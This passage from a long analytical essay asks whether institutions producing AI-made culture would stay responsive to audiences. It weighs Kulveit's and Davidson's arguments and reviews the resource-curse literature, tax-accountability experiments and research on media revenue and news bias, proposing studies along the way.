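Davidson's argument requires people to have money to spend, and Drago expects them to have little once they lose their jobs. Davidson accepts that wages will disappear in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Income would then go to the owners of capital, who he says are a small fraction of humanity. Suppose audiences now spend 100 on culture, 80 of it from wages and 20 from investments. If wages vanish and spending from investments triples, the total falls to 60. Humans would still dominate demand, as Davidson predicts, but they would be a much smaller group. Free services would not help the rest much, because advertisers have little reason to pay for the attention of people who cannot buy anything.

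As a remedy, Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Everyone would then have an income without the state redistributing money every year. One reply was that these people would be more exposed than workers, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit added that investments are worth something only while the state enforces property rights, so the plan makes people more dependent on the state.

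Kulveit has complained about this pattern of argument more generally, calling it a "shell game". When he says that automation will leave people poor, critics answer that the state will redistribute. When he says that states will stop needing their citizens, they answer that cultural values and democratic institutions will hold. When he says that culture itself may drift, they suggest an economic or political solution. He thinks each answer is reasonable alone, but each relies on a safeguard from another domain, and the declining need for humans weakens all the domains at once. Davidson relies on money to protect culture and, for most people, on the state to protect their money. But voters are supposed to control the state, and culture shapes what voters believe.

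Davidson has a good answer, which is that the dependence works in both directions. If the economy, the state and culture all start out in reasonable shape, they might keep one another that way. The shell-game objection shows that the safeguards could fail together, not that they will. It also has little force until AI replaces workers across much of the economy, because audiences will still have money of their own before then.

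Kulveit's other reply would apply even if everyone stayed rich. He says economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but to some extent culture is "what the consumers are made of". Whoever produces most of the culture therefore shapes the demand for it. He points to anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, many with little economic power, that often influence right-wing political debate on American Twitter. Davidson answered that humans will own the AIs that make culture, so they will still control what shapes people's preferences. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that humans already own the businesses that produce clickbait. This objection seems right, because human ownership gives control to shareholders, whose interests can differ from the audience's.

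Sahoo (2026) takes this further in *Memetic Capture*, arguing that people judge culture by standards they learned from it, so a gradual change may never feel like a loss or prompt the boycott that should have stopped it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes how a platform could cause such a change, for instance by learning which emotions keep people engaged or by making it psychologically hard to leave. The paper argues that satisfying a preference the platform induced is not the same as helping someone flourish. Davidson's copying mechanism is vulnerable to the same problem, because people copy those who seem to be doing well and learn partly from their culture what doing well looks like. If everyone sees the same material, there may also be nobody unaffected to copy.

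Sahoo's claim is too strong if it means that people cannot notice at all, since many regret the hours they spend on clickbait. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment, run before the 2018 American elections, in which people gave up Facebook. They followed the news less, but they also became less polarised and reported greater well-being. This complicates both Davidson's view, because people had been choosing something that apparently made them less happy, and Sahoo's, because they could tell the difference once they had stopped.

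### An observation that would separate the two views

Institutions that stop depending on either creators or audiences, but still depend on the other, can help show which group keeps culture responsive. A publisher that drops its writers and then loses subscribers doesn't help decide the question, because people on both sides expect readers to leave when the work gets noticeably worse.

| What changes | Prediction if audiences keep culture responsive | Prediction if creators do |
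|---|---|---|
| A publisher replaces its creators but still lives on subscriptions | It serves readers as well as before | It serves readers worse, especially in ways they cannot see |
| A publisher keeps its creators but no longer needs its readers' money | It serves readers worse | It serves readers about as well as before |

Sales and reader ratings would be poor measures because they cover only what was published. Better measures would include the number of critical stories about the publisher's advertisers and owner, corrections of errors that no reader had reported, and works unlike anything the audience had chosen before. All three could fall even if subscribers remained happy.

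The comparison would also have to separate the effects of AI from those of a lack of money. Publishers that replace their writers are often short of money, which makes a newspaper worse whoever writes it. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying a chain of similar local papers that switched to AI a few at a time, in random order, and comparing the papers that had switched with those still waiting. Because the papers may have shaped their readers' tastes, researchers could also follow the Facebook experiment and have some readers go a month without their paper before judging it.

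## The case that the resource curse is too weak or too conditional to carry over

Both positions so far assume that institutions serve the people they depend on, and disagree only about whether those people are creators or audiences. The best-known evidence for this assumption comes from oil states, and political scientists have argued about that evidence for twenty-five years. Most now think that oil makes governments less accountable only under certain conditions, and some think it has no such effect.

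### What Ross found

Ross gave each of 113 states a score from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) for every year from 1971 to 1997. He tested whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its GDP, predicted its score five years later. The lag makes it less likely that his results reflect an effect of politics on oil. He also controlled for each country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was an advanced industrial country.

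Additional oil exports worth 10 per cent of GDP were associated with a democracy score about a third of a point lower. At that rate, a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where exports were about 45 per cent of GDP, would score about 1.5 points lower than a country with no oil exports. That difference is noticeable but much smaller than the gap between a democracy and a dictatorship.

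Oil also raises incomes, which tends to favour democracy, so the net loss was smaller than this and depended on how rich the country already was. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people found a field that let it export $10 billion of oil a year. The country would lose 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

To test his explanations, Ross added measures to the model one at a time. If oil does harm by keeping taxes low, for example, taking account of taxes should reduce oil's remaining effect.

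| Explanation | Measure added | Link with democracy | Change in the oil effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes | More democratic | 17 per cent smaller |
| Patronage | Government consumption | Less democratic | 7 per cent smaller |
| Groups that never form | Size of government relative to the economy | Less democratic | None |
| Repression | Military spending | Less democratic, but only weakly | 6 per cent smaller |
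| Repression | Size of the armed forces | Less democratic | 7 per cent larger |

The results for modernization were mixed. Industrial employment was associated with democracy, but there was only weak evidence that oil kept people out of industrial jobs, and schooling made no measurable difference. Ross had no data on independent groups, so he used the size of government as an indirect substitute. He called all these tests suggestive because the data were incomplete.

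Taxation matters most to the analogy because a studio's need for scripts resembles a ruler's need for taxes. It did best in these tests but accounted for only about a sixth of the oil effect. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect, which he took to mean that people respond to a tax rise immediately or not at all.

A footnote in the same article contains a more serious problem. When Ross reran his main model with country fixed effects, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Fixed effects compare each country with its own average over time, instead of with other countries. Two invented countries show the difference:

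| | Oil exports in 1975 | Oil exports in 1995 | Democracy score in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 per cent of GDP | 50 per cent of GDP | 2 |
| Country B | None | 10 per cent of GDP | 8 |

Comparing A with B suggests that oil is very bad for democracy. But oil exports grew by the same amount in both countries and neither country's democracy score changed, so comparing each country with itself suggests that oil has no effect on it. Perhaps A already had an absolute monarch and a loyal army before drilling began. Fixed effects remove the influence of any such lasting difference.

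They can also remove a real effect of oil. If A found oil in 1950 and became a dictatorship because of it, the harm happened before the data begin, and the method would treat it as a permanent feature of the country. Ross's footnote therefore doesn't show whether oil is harmless or whether 27 years were too few to detect the harm.

### Two centuries of data

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 to follow countries from before they found oil. They found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarianism. In many versions of their tests, it was associated with slightly more democracy, which they called a resource blessing.

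In their 2008 draft of *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo distrusted comparisons between countries because, they argued, these imply that Venezuela could have developed like Denmark if it had never found oil. They thought Colombia was a better guide. The two countries were one until 1830, and both were poor, racially stratified and authoritarian when Venezuela discovered oil in 1917. Colombia found none until 1977, and then very little. If the neighbours' political institutions did not diverge dramatically after 1917, it is hard to argue that oil made much difference to Venezuela's.

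Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the 1970s and wrong about the period since. Most of the added years contain little information about oil. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars, until 1918. Only four did in 1949, and 49 did by 2006. Between 1940 and 1980, countries above this threshold became democratic at almost the same rate as the rest. After 1980, countries below it were more than twice as likely to become democratic as those above it. With a threshold of $500, they were five times as likely.

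Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the rent. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies, sometimes called the Seven Sisters, kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries, so autocrats there could not use that money to buy support. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

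Andersen and Ross also objected to how Haber and Menaldo examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one, finding signs of a curse in only eight. Many of these countries did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more, and examining only the first group leaves out the control group needed to judge oil's effect. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to Haber and Menaldo's other tests, which included countries without oil. For those, Andersen and Ross kept the original model, including its country fixed effects, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They then found a negative effect.

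The size of the effect depends heavily on the date chosen for the change. If the change came in 1980, an increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the same increase lowered the score by 4.7 points. Even with the later date, oil explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in oil producers' scores.

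Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, because they lacked reliable data on it. Many countries also democratised in the 1980s and 1990s, so oil money may have begun to matter when autocrats first faced strong pressure to democratise. The two explanations are compatible, since a windfall helps a ruler only if he controls it and needs it.

Lall, in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, found that missing data was one reason the two sides had disagreed. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, and researchers usually discard any observation with a gap in it. Lall instead used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values predicted from the rest of the data and runs the analysis once for each completed version. The final estimate is the average of the results, and its margin of error is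 wider when they differ more.

The missing data had biased the two sides' results in opposite directions. Ross's sample left out many autocracies with little oil, which exaggerated the link between oil and autocracy. When Lall filled the gaps, the oil effect shrank to about a fifth of its original size, and it lost statistical significance after Lall controlled for regional differences. Haber and Menaldo's sample left out 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never become democratic. With these included, the apparent blessing disappeared and the post-1980 curse grew somewhat larger.

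Imputed values are still guesses, and about 7,000 of the 17,206 observations in this last test had been too incomplete to use before. But Lall reanalysed several other studies, with different data and methods, and the results also pointed to a curse that began around 1980, which is now the best-supported version of the claim.

### Autocracies, democracies and the Gulf

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and defends a narrower claim than Ross made in 2001. He thinks the evidence is strong that oil helps autocracies survive, but the evidence on democracies is mixed. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, while others, such as *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei 2011), find no effect. A few suggest that oil endangers democracies that are poor or have weak institutions. Ross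 also distinguishes a lasting high level of oil income, which seems to protect autocrats, from a sudden rise, which has no consistent effect. Autocrats may need several good years to build up savings and a reliable system for handing out money.

Sceptics worry that causation runs the other way, with badly governed countries pumping more oil. Ross answers that they pump less because investors avoid them. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do. Bias from this source would therefore lead studies to understate any curse.

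Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, remain unconvinced by the evidence for the curse. They point out that some researchers test whether oil makes countries less democratic, while others test whether it keeps autocracies in place, so the many positive results do not add up to strong support for either claim. They also find that the pattern varies widely by region. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have tended to become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Southeast Asia's producers have divided between the two, and most of Africa's made some progress toward democracy before stalling.

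They conclude that any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may have modestly helped new democracies to last. Even the Gulf evidence may be misleading because of what they call survivorship bias. Many small monarchies elsewhere were absorbed by larger neighbours. If oil helped the Gulf principalities survive as separate states, it explains why these autocracies are in the data, but it didn't stop countries that would have existed anyway from becoming democratic. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* examines a similar possibility in Brunei, going back to the first oil exploration under colonial rule.

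Smith and Waldner also describe a finding that doesn't fit their regional account. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe studied American states with oil and coal, going back to the late 1920s. Greater resource wealth was associated with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, even though private companies owned the oil and coal. These states remained democracies, so a study that counted only changes of regime would have missed the effect.

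### Institutions that came before the windfall

Norway is the usual counterexample to the curse. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth over 13 per cent of GDP, slightly more than Iran's in 1983, and it was still a stable democracy. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl credits the state that Norway had built before it found oil. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) recounts her argument that officials used routine procedures to settle disputes over the money, corrected bad decisions and limited the scramble for favours. Norway was also already rich, so its government felt no great need for a new source of revenue.

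The Norwegian case can also be read as consistent with the rule that institutions serve those they depend on. Norway kept taxing its citizens heavily, so its government never stopped depending on them. On this reading, Norway's institutions helped by preserving that dependence when politicians could have let it lapse.

Botswana's economy depended on diamonds, and the country topped Ross's list of mineral exporters, with these exports worth 35 per cent of GDP. He nevertheless named it among the countries that had done relatively well despite their resources. It has held regular elections since independence in 1966. A common explanation is that Tswana chiefs traditionally had to defend their decisions before public assemblies, and that the new state inherited this habit of consultation. But the same party governed until it lost the 2024 election, and its long run in office would also be expected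 if windfalls help incumbents. Botswana may not need a special explanation, because although Ross's first study found that minerals did as much harm as oil, by 2015 he thought that only petroleum was consistently linked to less democracy.

Two countries that differ from their neighbours in so many ways cannot settle the matter. Bhavnani and colleagues found a better test in Brazil, where a 1997 law divides offshore oil royalties among municipalities. The formula depends on geography, population and the oil price, none of which a mayor can change. They followed 939 municipalities through four elections between 2000 and 2012. They measured the prior strength of local institutions by the share of local GDP that each municipality collected in taxes in 2000.

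Where tax collection was weak, a one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised the mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points, against an average of about 30 per cent. Where tax collection was strong, the money made no measurable difference. The effect in places with weak tax collection looks more like patronage than a reward for good government, because mayors there also hired more public employees and spent more on administration and on their campaigns.

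Geography distributed the royalties, but not good institutions, more or less at random. Using taxes to measure institutions also brings back the ambiguity of the Norwegian case. A municipality that collects a lot of tax may have competent auditors, or its mayor may be careful because residents are paying. Bhavnani and colleagues got a similar result when they counted local councils that oversee schools, policing and planning, which suggests that oversight matters in its own right. However, their council data began only after the windfalls had started.

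Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, is a more recent case. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, argue that oil has not transformed its politics as the curse would predict. They see serious threats to Guyanese democracy, but trace them to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society and to politicians' weak commitment to democratic rules. This supports the view that the conditions that existed before oil matter most, though the slow effects Ross describes may take more than a few years to appear.

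Wiens (2013) uses a formal model to argue that the resource curse can itself keep bad institutions in place, so a country may not be able to simply reform them first. A ruler who profits from weak auditors has no reason to appoint strong ones, and the windfall gives him the means to resist reform.

### What this implies for a broadcaster and an AI-only service

Even if oil had no effect on any government, a studio could still ignore writers it did not need, because the calculation of what creators can demand does not rely on evidence from oil states. The critics' case is a stronger objection to the broader prediction that institutions generally become less responsive when they escape one form of dependence, since oil states are the main precedent for it.

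Suppose a national broadcaster, founded in the 1950s, replaces most of its writers and reporters with AI. It has a charter, an editorial code and an outside body that hears complaints. Suppose also that a new video service has never employed a human creator. The research on oil suggests different things about each.

If the effect of a windfall depends on institutions, the broadcaster should treat its audience much as before, as long as the complaints body can force it to correct a false report. But if managers choose that body's members, they can use the savings as the Brazilian mayors used royalties, to hire allies and promote themselves. The new service probably has fewer such checks, so it would be more like a municipality with weak institutions.

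Some checks on the broadcaster may also disappear with its creators. An outside regulator would survive, but an editorial code that reporters enforced by arguing with their editors might not. The broadcaster could follow Norway's example and deliberately preserve its dependence on creators, for instance by committing a fixed share of its budget to human work.

The history of nationalisation suggests that the analogy depends on who keeps the money. If a lab with the only good generator takes most of what the broadcaster saves on creators, the broadcaster is in much the same position as an oil state in the days of the Seven Sisters. If generators are cheap and every rival has one, competition may force the broadcaster to pass the savings on to viewers through lower prices. The broadcaster keeps the savings only if the generator is cheap and its income is protected, perhaps by a compulsory licence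 fee.

In all three cases the broadcaster can do without its creators, but only in the last does it have spare money that lets it ignore its audience too. The new service has no licence fee, and anyone can copy its methods, so it will probably have to please its viewers despite its weak institutions. That could change if the lab that owned the generator also owned the service, or if a network effect made the service more valuable to each user as more people joined, and so harder for users to leave individually.

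The evidence that oil preserves autocracies better than it creates them suggests a different danger for the broadcaster. Cheap AI-made programmes give a broadcaster that already listens to its viewers little reason to stop. But if it has neglected younger viewers for years, and falling income was about to force it to change, the savings could let it carry on as before. This effect would be easy to miss because the broadcaster could still improve, only less than similar broadcasters that had kept their creators, just as oil states became more democratic after the 1970s but less so than other countries. Researchers would need to compare broadcasters that replaced their creators with those that kept them over several years, since a single year's savings might change very little.

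The new service has no earlier conduct to preserve, so the terms its founders chose are likely to last. If it is unresponsive, AI may not have made it so, because people who dislike negotiating with writers or answering complaints may be especially likely to start a company without writers. Comparing AI-only services with traditional broadcasters would then repeat the problem with the Gulf principalities. AI would explain why the unresponsive service existed, but the comparison wouldn't show what AI does to an existing institution.

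## Whether people demand more of what they pay for

Comparisons between countries can suggest that oil weakens accountability, but they provide little evidence of why. Beblawi's explanation is that people who pay no tax ask less of their government. Researchers can test this by having some people pay and comparing their demands with those of people who don't. If the effect is real and also applies to culture, people should expect more of a platform when they contribute to it.

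### A simulated tax in Indonesia

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) reported an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a poor farming district on Java whose government lived mostly on transfers from the central government. Canvassers visited people at home and paid them for their time. Each person in the windfall group earned 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, and kept it. Each person in the tax group earned 14,000, but the canvasser took back 4,000 as a simulated tax and laid it on a board representing the district budget, so both groups ended up with the same amount. The canvassers also told the tax group that 40 per cent of the budget came from taxes, and the windfall group that 80 per cent came from central transfers, natural resources and other windfalls.

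Half of each group then learned how the district spent its money, while the other half heard unrelated facts about the district. Only about 30 per cent of the money went on programmes and services for citizens, but people had guessed about 55 per cent.

Paler's thesis, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), reports that 81 per cent of the tax group wanted to learn more about how the government spent its budget, compared with 76 per cent of the windfall group. Paler also gave everyone a postcard to the district government, on which they could say they were satisfied or ask for better performance. Returning it took a walk of about ten minutes. The tax made no difference to how many people returned the card, with 78 per cent of the tax group and 79 per cent of the windfall group doing so. It affected what they wrote only among the half who had not seen the spending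 figures. In that half, the share asking for better performance minus the share expressing satisfaction was 6 points higher in the tax group.

The spending figures made about another third of respondents in each group dissatisfied with the budget, while the tax alone barely changed dissatisfaction. Once they knew about the waste, people who had paid nothing resented it as much as those who had paid.

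Loomas, Miske and colleagues (2022), in *PALER AmPoliSciRev 2013 Pxp7*, reran Paler's analysis with her data and code. They checked eight claims and reproduced three precisely and four approximately, but could not reproduce the eighth. An online atlas of replications counts this as a failed reproduction of Paler's study, which is harsh given that seven of the eight claims were reproduced. Rerunning the same data only checks the calculations and can't show whether other people would react the same way.

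### Loss or ownership

Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, uses loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, to explain the effect of taxes. In her model, citizens judge their situation against their income before tax. Suppose a government has enough money to give each citizen services worth 5, but officials steal 3 of it. A citizen who paid no tax gains 2 instead of 5, while one who paid a tax of 5 gets only 2 back and ends up 3 below their pre-tax income. If losses count double, the theft lowers the first citizen's satisfaction by 3 units and the second's by 6. If protesting is worth the trouble only when the theft lowers someone's satisfaction by more than 4, only the taxpayer will protest.

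Martin tested this with laboratory games in Uganda. A "leader" divided a fund with a "citizen", who could pay to punish a leader for keeping too much. Each game was played only once, so citizens gained nothing material by punishing. Citizens were about 12 per cent more willing to punish when the fund came from a tax on them, and the increase was 30 per cent among those with the most experience of paying taxes.

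She also points to two events in Uganda in 2012. When the town of Lira stopped collecting rubbish from its market, vendors who paid market fees dumped stinking rubbish in front of City Hall, and collection quickly resumed. When investigators found that almost $20 million of foreign aid had vanished from the prime minister's office, there was little public reaction. The contrast fits her theory, but the vendors were also losing customers to the smell and might have protested even if they had paid no fees.

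de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Owning It*, proposed that people make demands about money they regard as their own, and that paying tax is only one way to create that feeling. They used a similar game with 1,032 citizens in Uganda. The leader had 10 units to divide, and each citizen named the smallest share he would accept. If the leader gave less, the citizen paid 1 unit and the leader lost 4. Citizens who had paid a tax into the fund demanded 0.42 units more than citizens who had not.

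The researchers then ran the game without a tax and told some citizens that 5 of the 10 units represented their share of the country's oil money. This raised the amount citizens demanded by 0.44 units, and a similar message about foreign aid raised it by 0.40. Telling people only that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans had no effect.

Loss aversion cannot easily explain the oil and aid results, because those citizens never had the money to lose. Paler also found no sign that people who had paid the tax felt a loss. When she offered people gambles, those who had paid were no keener than the others to win back 4,000 rupiah. They were slightly more likely to say that the budget belonged to citizens (80 per cent against 77). Loss may still play some part, since feelings of ownership accounted for only about half of the tax effect in *Owning It*.

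If ownership matters more than payment, people could make strong demands on a service they have never paid for. A musician who learns that a company trained its song generator on her albums might demand more of the company than one who hears that the generator was trained on the world's music. The first message resembles the one that worked in Uganda, and the second resembles the one that did not.

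### Earned money and held money

Unlike oil money, tax money is usually money that citizens worked for and had before the government took it. Sjursen (2023), in *Accountability and taxation*, separated these two features in an online experiment with Americans. She paired each citizen with a leader who controlled a fund of $2. The leader could keep the money or invest it in a common pool, which grew by half and was then split equally between the two. For every amount the leader might invest, the citizen decided whether to spend 5 cents to take 50 cents from the leader.

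Sjursen varied where the $2 came from. In the baseline condition it was a windfall that went straight to the leader. In the others, the pair's work produced the money, or they received it first and then paid it as tax, or both. Everyone kept the same amount after tax. The table shows how much more willing citizens were to punish than in the baseline, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

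| | Money went straight to the leader | Citizen held the money, then paid it as tax |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall | Baseline | 0.13 |
| Earned by work | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Sjursen counts the difference as significant only in the condition with both features, and by a lenient standard (*p* was about 0.06). Willingness to punish rose from 0.30 to 0.37 on her scale, where 1 would mean punishing even a leader who invested everything.

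She concludes that the combination of earning and holding the money raises demands, but her figures show no sign that combining them adds to their separate effects. Those effects sum to 0.17, almost the same as the 0.19 for both together. With 739 citizens spread over four conditions, the experiment was also too small to show whether holding the money would have been enough by itself.

Paying taxes made citizens more demanding, but leaders did not invest significantly more when the money came from taxes than when it was a windfall. Leaders who play only one game cannot learn from being punished, so repeated contact might produce a different result. Still, the analogy requires both that paying makes people more demanding and that leaders respond to their demands.

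### Payments people do not notice

Many people pay taxes without noticing, such as the value-added tax included in shop prices. In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues compared direct taxes with taxes on purchases in further laboratory games in Uganda. When both taxes were equally visible, the purchase tax made citizens more willing to punish leaders, as the direct tax did. Making the purchase tax less visible halved its effect.

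People probably notice a new purchase tax at first and then get used to the higher price. They pay a merchant rather than the government, and what they buy draws their attention away from the tax. Almost everyone in Uganda pays purchase taxes, but in a survey, Ugandans were much less likely to report paying them than to report paying direct taxes.

The clearest null result comes from *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2019), which reports identical experiments on representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. According to an earlier version, *Taxation without Representation?*, about half of the participants signed petitions and donated money to have government spending scrutinised, but they were no more likely to do so for taxes than for oil or aid. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest that value-added tax hides what people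 pay, and that people already feel they own all three kinds of revenue. In related experiments in the same two countries, de la Cuesta and Milner found no evidence that aid prompts stronger demands than oil.

Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, found mostly null results in Peru. In an experiment with a planned sample of 1,950 people in mining districts, they told some participants that a given sum in the local budget came from local taxes and told others that it came from mining royalties. Some also heard a sentence meant to make them feel the money was theirs. This slightly increased feelings of ownership over taxes but had no significant effect on feelings about royalties. Neither version made people more likely to sign a request for a public meeting with the mayor, or to give up a tenth of their payment to send the mayor a message.

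Alvarado and colleagues did find more interest in monitoring the government among people who heard the ownership message about taxes and then said they felt ownership. They had not planned this comparison in advance, and it is weak evidence. People who felt ownership were more interested in accountability even in the control group, which heard no message. Selecting them from the group that heard the message could therefore produce the same result even if the message had no effect.

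The field test in *Owning It* was also less successful than its games. Alvarado and colleagues report that it increased feelings of ownership but had no significant effect on what people did, except in one subgroup. They also describe an experiment by Weigel in Congo, where the government collected a real property tax, newly introduced, in some neighbourhoods. Residents there became more likely to attend town hall meetings and submit evaluations of the government. Weigel's explanation is that collecting the tax showed people the state was more capable than they had thought, so asking it for things seemed more worthwhile. He does not attribute the change to the payment itself.

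The experiments suggest that paying makes people somewhat more demanding, mainly when they notice the payment and when demanding something takes little effort. The effects are small in games and often disappear when people have to act in real life.

### Creators, subscribers and viewers

Sjursen's two features give different predictions for the groups that contribute to a cultural platform.

| Group | Did their work produce the money? | Did they hold the money first? | Predicted effect on demands |
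|---|---|---|---|
| Creators paid in royalties | Yes | No | Small |
| Subscribers who live on wages | Yes | Yes | Largest, if they notice the payment |
| Viewers of advertising | Partly, through what they buy | Yes, but they paid it to shops | Small, because they hardly notice |

A streaming service takes its share of revenue before paying musicians. This resembles the condition in which citizens' work produced the fund but the money went straight to the leader. Demands barely rose in that condition. Sjursen's results suggest that musicians might object more strongly to the same deduction if the service paid them in full and then billed them for its share.

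The prediction for creators is the least reliable of the three, because they contribute work as well as money. A novelist has the manuscript before she hands it to a publisher, and may still think of it as hers afterward. None of these experiments asked anyone to contribute something they had made. Creators also depend on the platform for a living, which gives them a reason to make demands that has nothing to do with loss aversion.

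Subscribers are the most like Sjursen's taxpayers, though not all have both features. A teenager on a parent's account has neither earned nor held the money. Automatic renewal can make a subscription as easy to forget as a purchase tax. A customer who gets a music service with her phone contract may never see a separate price.

Citizens in the games also had to pay to punish a leader, whereas subscribers save money by cancelling. A dissatisfied subscriber can therefore have a good reason to leave even without any added sense of loss or ownership. The experiments are more relevant to actions that take effort and bring little personal gain, such as writing a complaint or finding out who decides what the service promotes.

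Subscribers who feel entitled to more may also ask mainly for things that benefit themselves. Among the few people in Peru who paid to send the mayor a message, those who had heard that the budget came from taxes made more requests for private or local benefits than those who had heard that it came from mining. The comparison included only 65 people, and the researchers had expected the opposite. If the pattern held for culture, a subscriber might demand another series of her favourite drama but ignore how the service treats its writers.

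Viewers of advertising pay partly through the prices of advertised products, which hide the cost much as they hide value-added tax. They also give up attention, which they do have beforehand, but usually only a few seconds at a time. A long advert that nobody can skip is harder to overlook than a sponsored post in a feed, so viewers' demands might depend on the kind of advertising.

Replacing creators with AI does not change how audiences pay, so these experiments give no reason to think it would make subscribers less demanding. But a service might use the savings to drop its subscription fee and rely on advertising. That would move its audience from the group with the largest predicted effect to one with a small effect, so AI would indirectly make the audience less demanding.

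### An experiment on a platform

None of these experiments involved a cultural platform, and nobody appears to have run one that did. Researchers could adapt Sjursen's design by setting up a small music service and recruiting people to label songs for it. Every participant would keep $30 and the service would receive $30 for each of them, but the money would reach it in different ways:

| Group | What participants receive | How the service gets $30 |
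|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | $30 in wages | A grant pays |
| Earned only | $30 in wages | Their labelling earns a further $30, which goes straight to the service |
| Held only | $30 in wages and a $30 gift | They buy a subscription |
| Both features | $60 in wages | They buy a subscription |
| Advertising | $30 in wages | Advertisers pay |

The subscription would last three months, with no refunds, so that nobody could save money by cancelling. After a month, the researchers would make the service worse in the same way for everyone, for example by filling playlists with a sponsor's songs. They would tell half of each group about the change, to separate the effect of paying from the effect of knowing about it. They would then count how many people cancelled, filled in a long complaint form, or spent some of their own money on a report about how the service chose its songs.

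Such an experiment would need to be larger than Sjursen's. Each group would need about 435 people (2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.19)²) to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.19 standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent level. Testing whether earning and holding have an extra effect of that size when combined would take about 870 people in each of the first four groups.

The researchers would also need to study the people running the service, because it may not improve when listeners demand more. They could hire many playlist editors, give them different numbers of complaints, and tell only some that their pay depended on keeping those listeners. If editors who received more complaints made more changes, whether or not their pay was at stake, then listeners' demands would matter in themselves. If editors made changes only when their pay was at stake, listeners' leverage would come from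 the editors' dependence on them, however strongly the listeners felt about what they had paid.

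## Whether the source of revenue changes whom media serve

The experiments on taxation mostly measured what payers demand. The history of news is better evidence of what institutions do for the people who pay them, because newspapers and broadcasters switched between party money, advertising, subscriptions and public funding long before AI. Much of this history supports the premise that institutions serve those they depend on. But American newspapers became more independent and told their readers more while advertisers supplied a growing share of their income, which fits the rentier analogy poorly.

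### What each kind of income rewards

A news site that depends on advertising has to attract readers, preferably ones likely to buy what its advertisers sell, so it has a reason to publish whatever many people will look at. It also has to keep its advertisers, so it has a reason to soften its coverage of them. A story about faulty brakes can attract readers but put a carmaker's advertising at risk.

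A site funded by subscriptions has to persuade some readers to pay and keep paying, and it can ignore everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article about a celebrity's wedding attracts 100,000 readers and 10 new subscribers, while an investigation of the local water company attracts 5,000 readers and 60 new subscribers. If advertisers pay one cent per reader, the wedding article earns $1,000 and the investigation earns $50. If the site instead relies on subscriptions worth $100 each, the wedding article earns $1,000 and the investigation earns $6,000. A paywall could therefore give the site a reason to investigate the water company, but also keep most of the town from reading the investigation.

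A publicly funded broadcaster has to satisfy whoever sets its budget. Viewers have some influence if politicians are afraid to close a popular programme, but a minister may care more about how the evening news treats the government.

### Advertisers and car recalls

*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), by Beattie and colleagues, examines how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. A newspaper may ignore a story that would embarrass an advertiser because its readers aren't interested. Recalls avoid this problem because readers want to know about defects that could hurt them, while carmakers want little coverage. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years, and readers could hardly punish omissions they didn't know about.

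Advertisers don't influence every publication equally. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) describes a study by Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz, which found that personal finance magazines tended to recommend mutual funds that had advertised with them, but national newspapers did not. One likely reason is that a finance magazine gets much of its advertising from a single industry. The bias seems to have cost readers little, since the funds the magazines would probably have recommended without it earned similar returns.

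### How American newspapers left the parties

*The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) found that 89 per cent of political dailies in large American cities declared a party affiliation in 1870, while the other 11 per cent were independent. By 1920 the independent share had risen to 62 per cent, or 40 per cent without the papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democrat".

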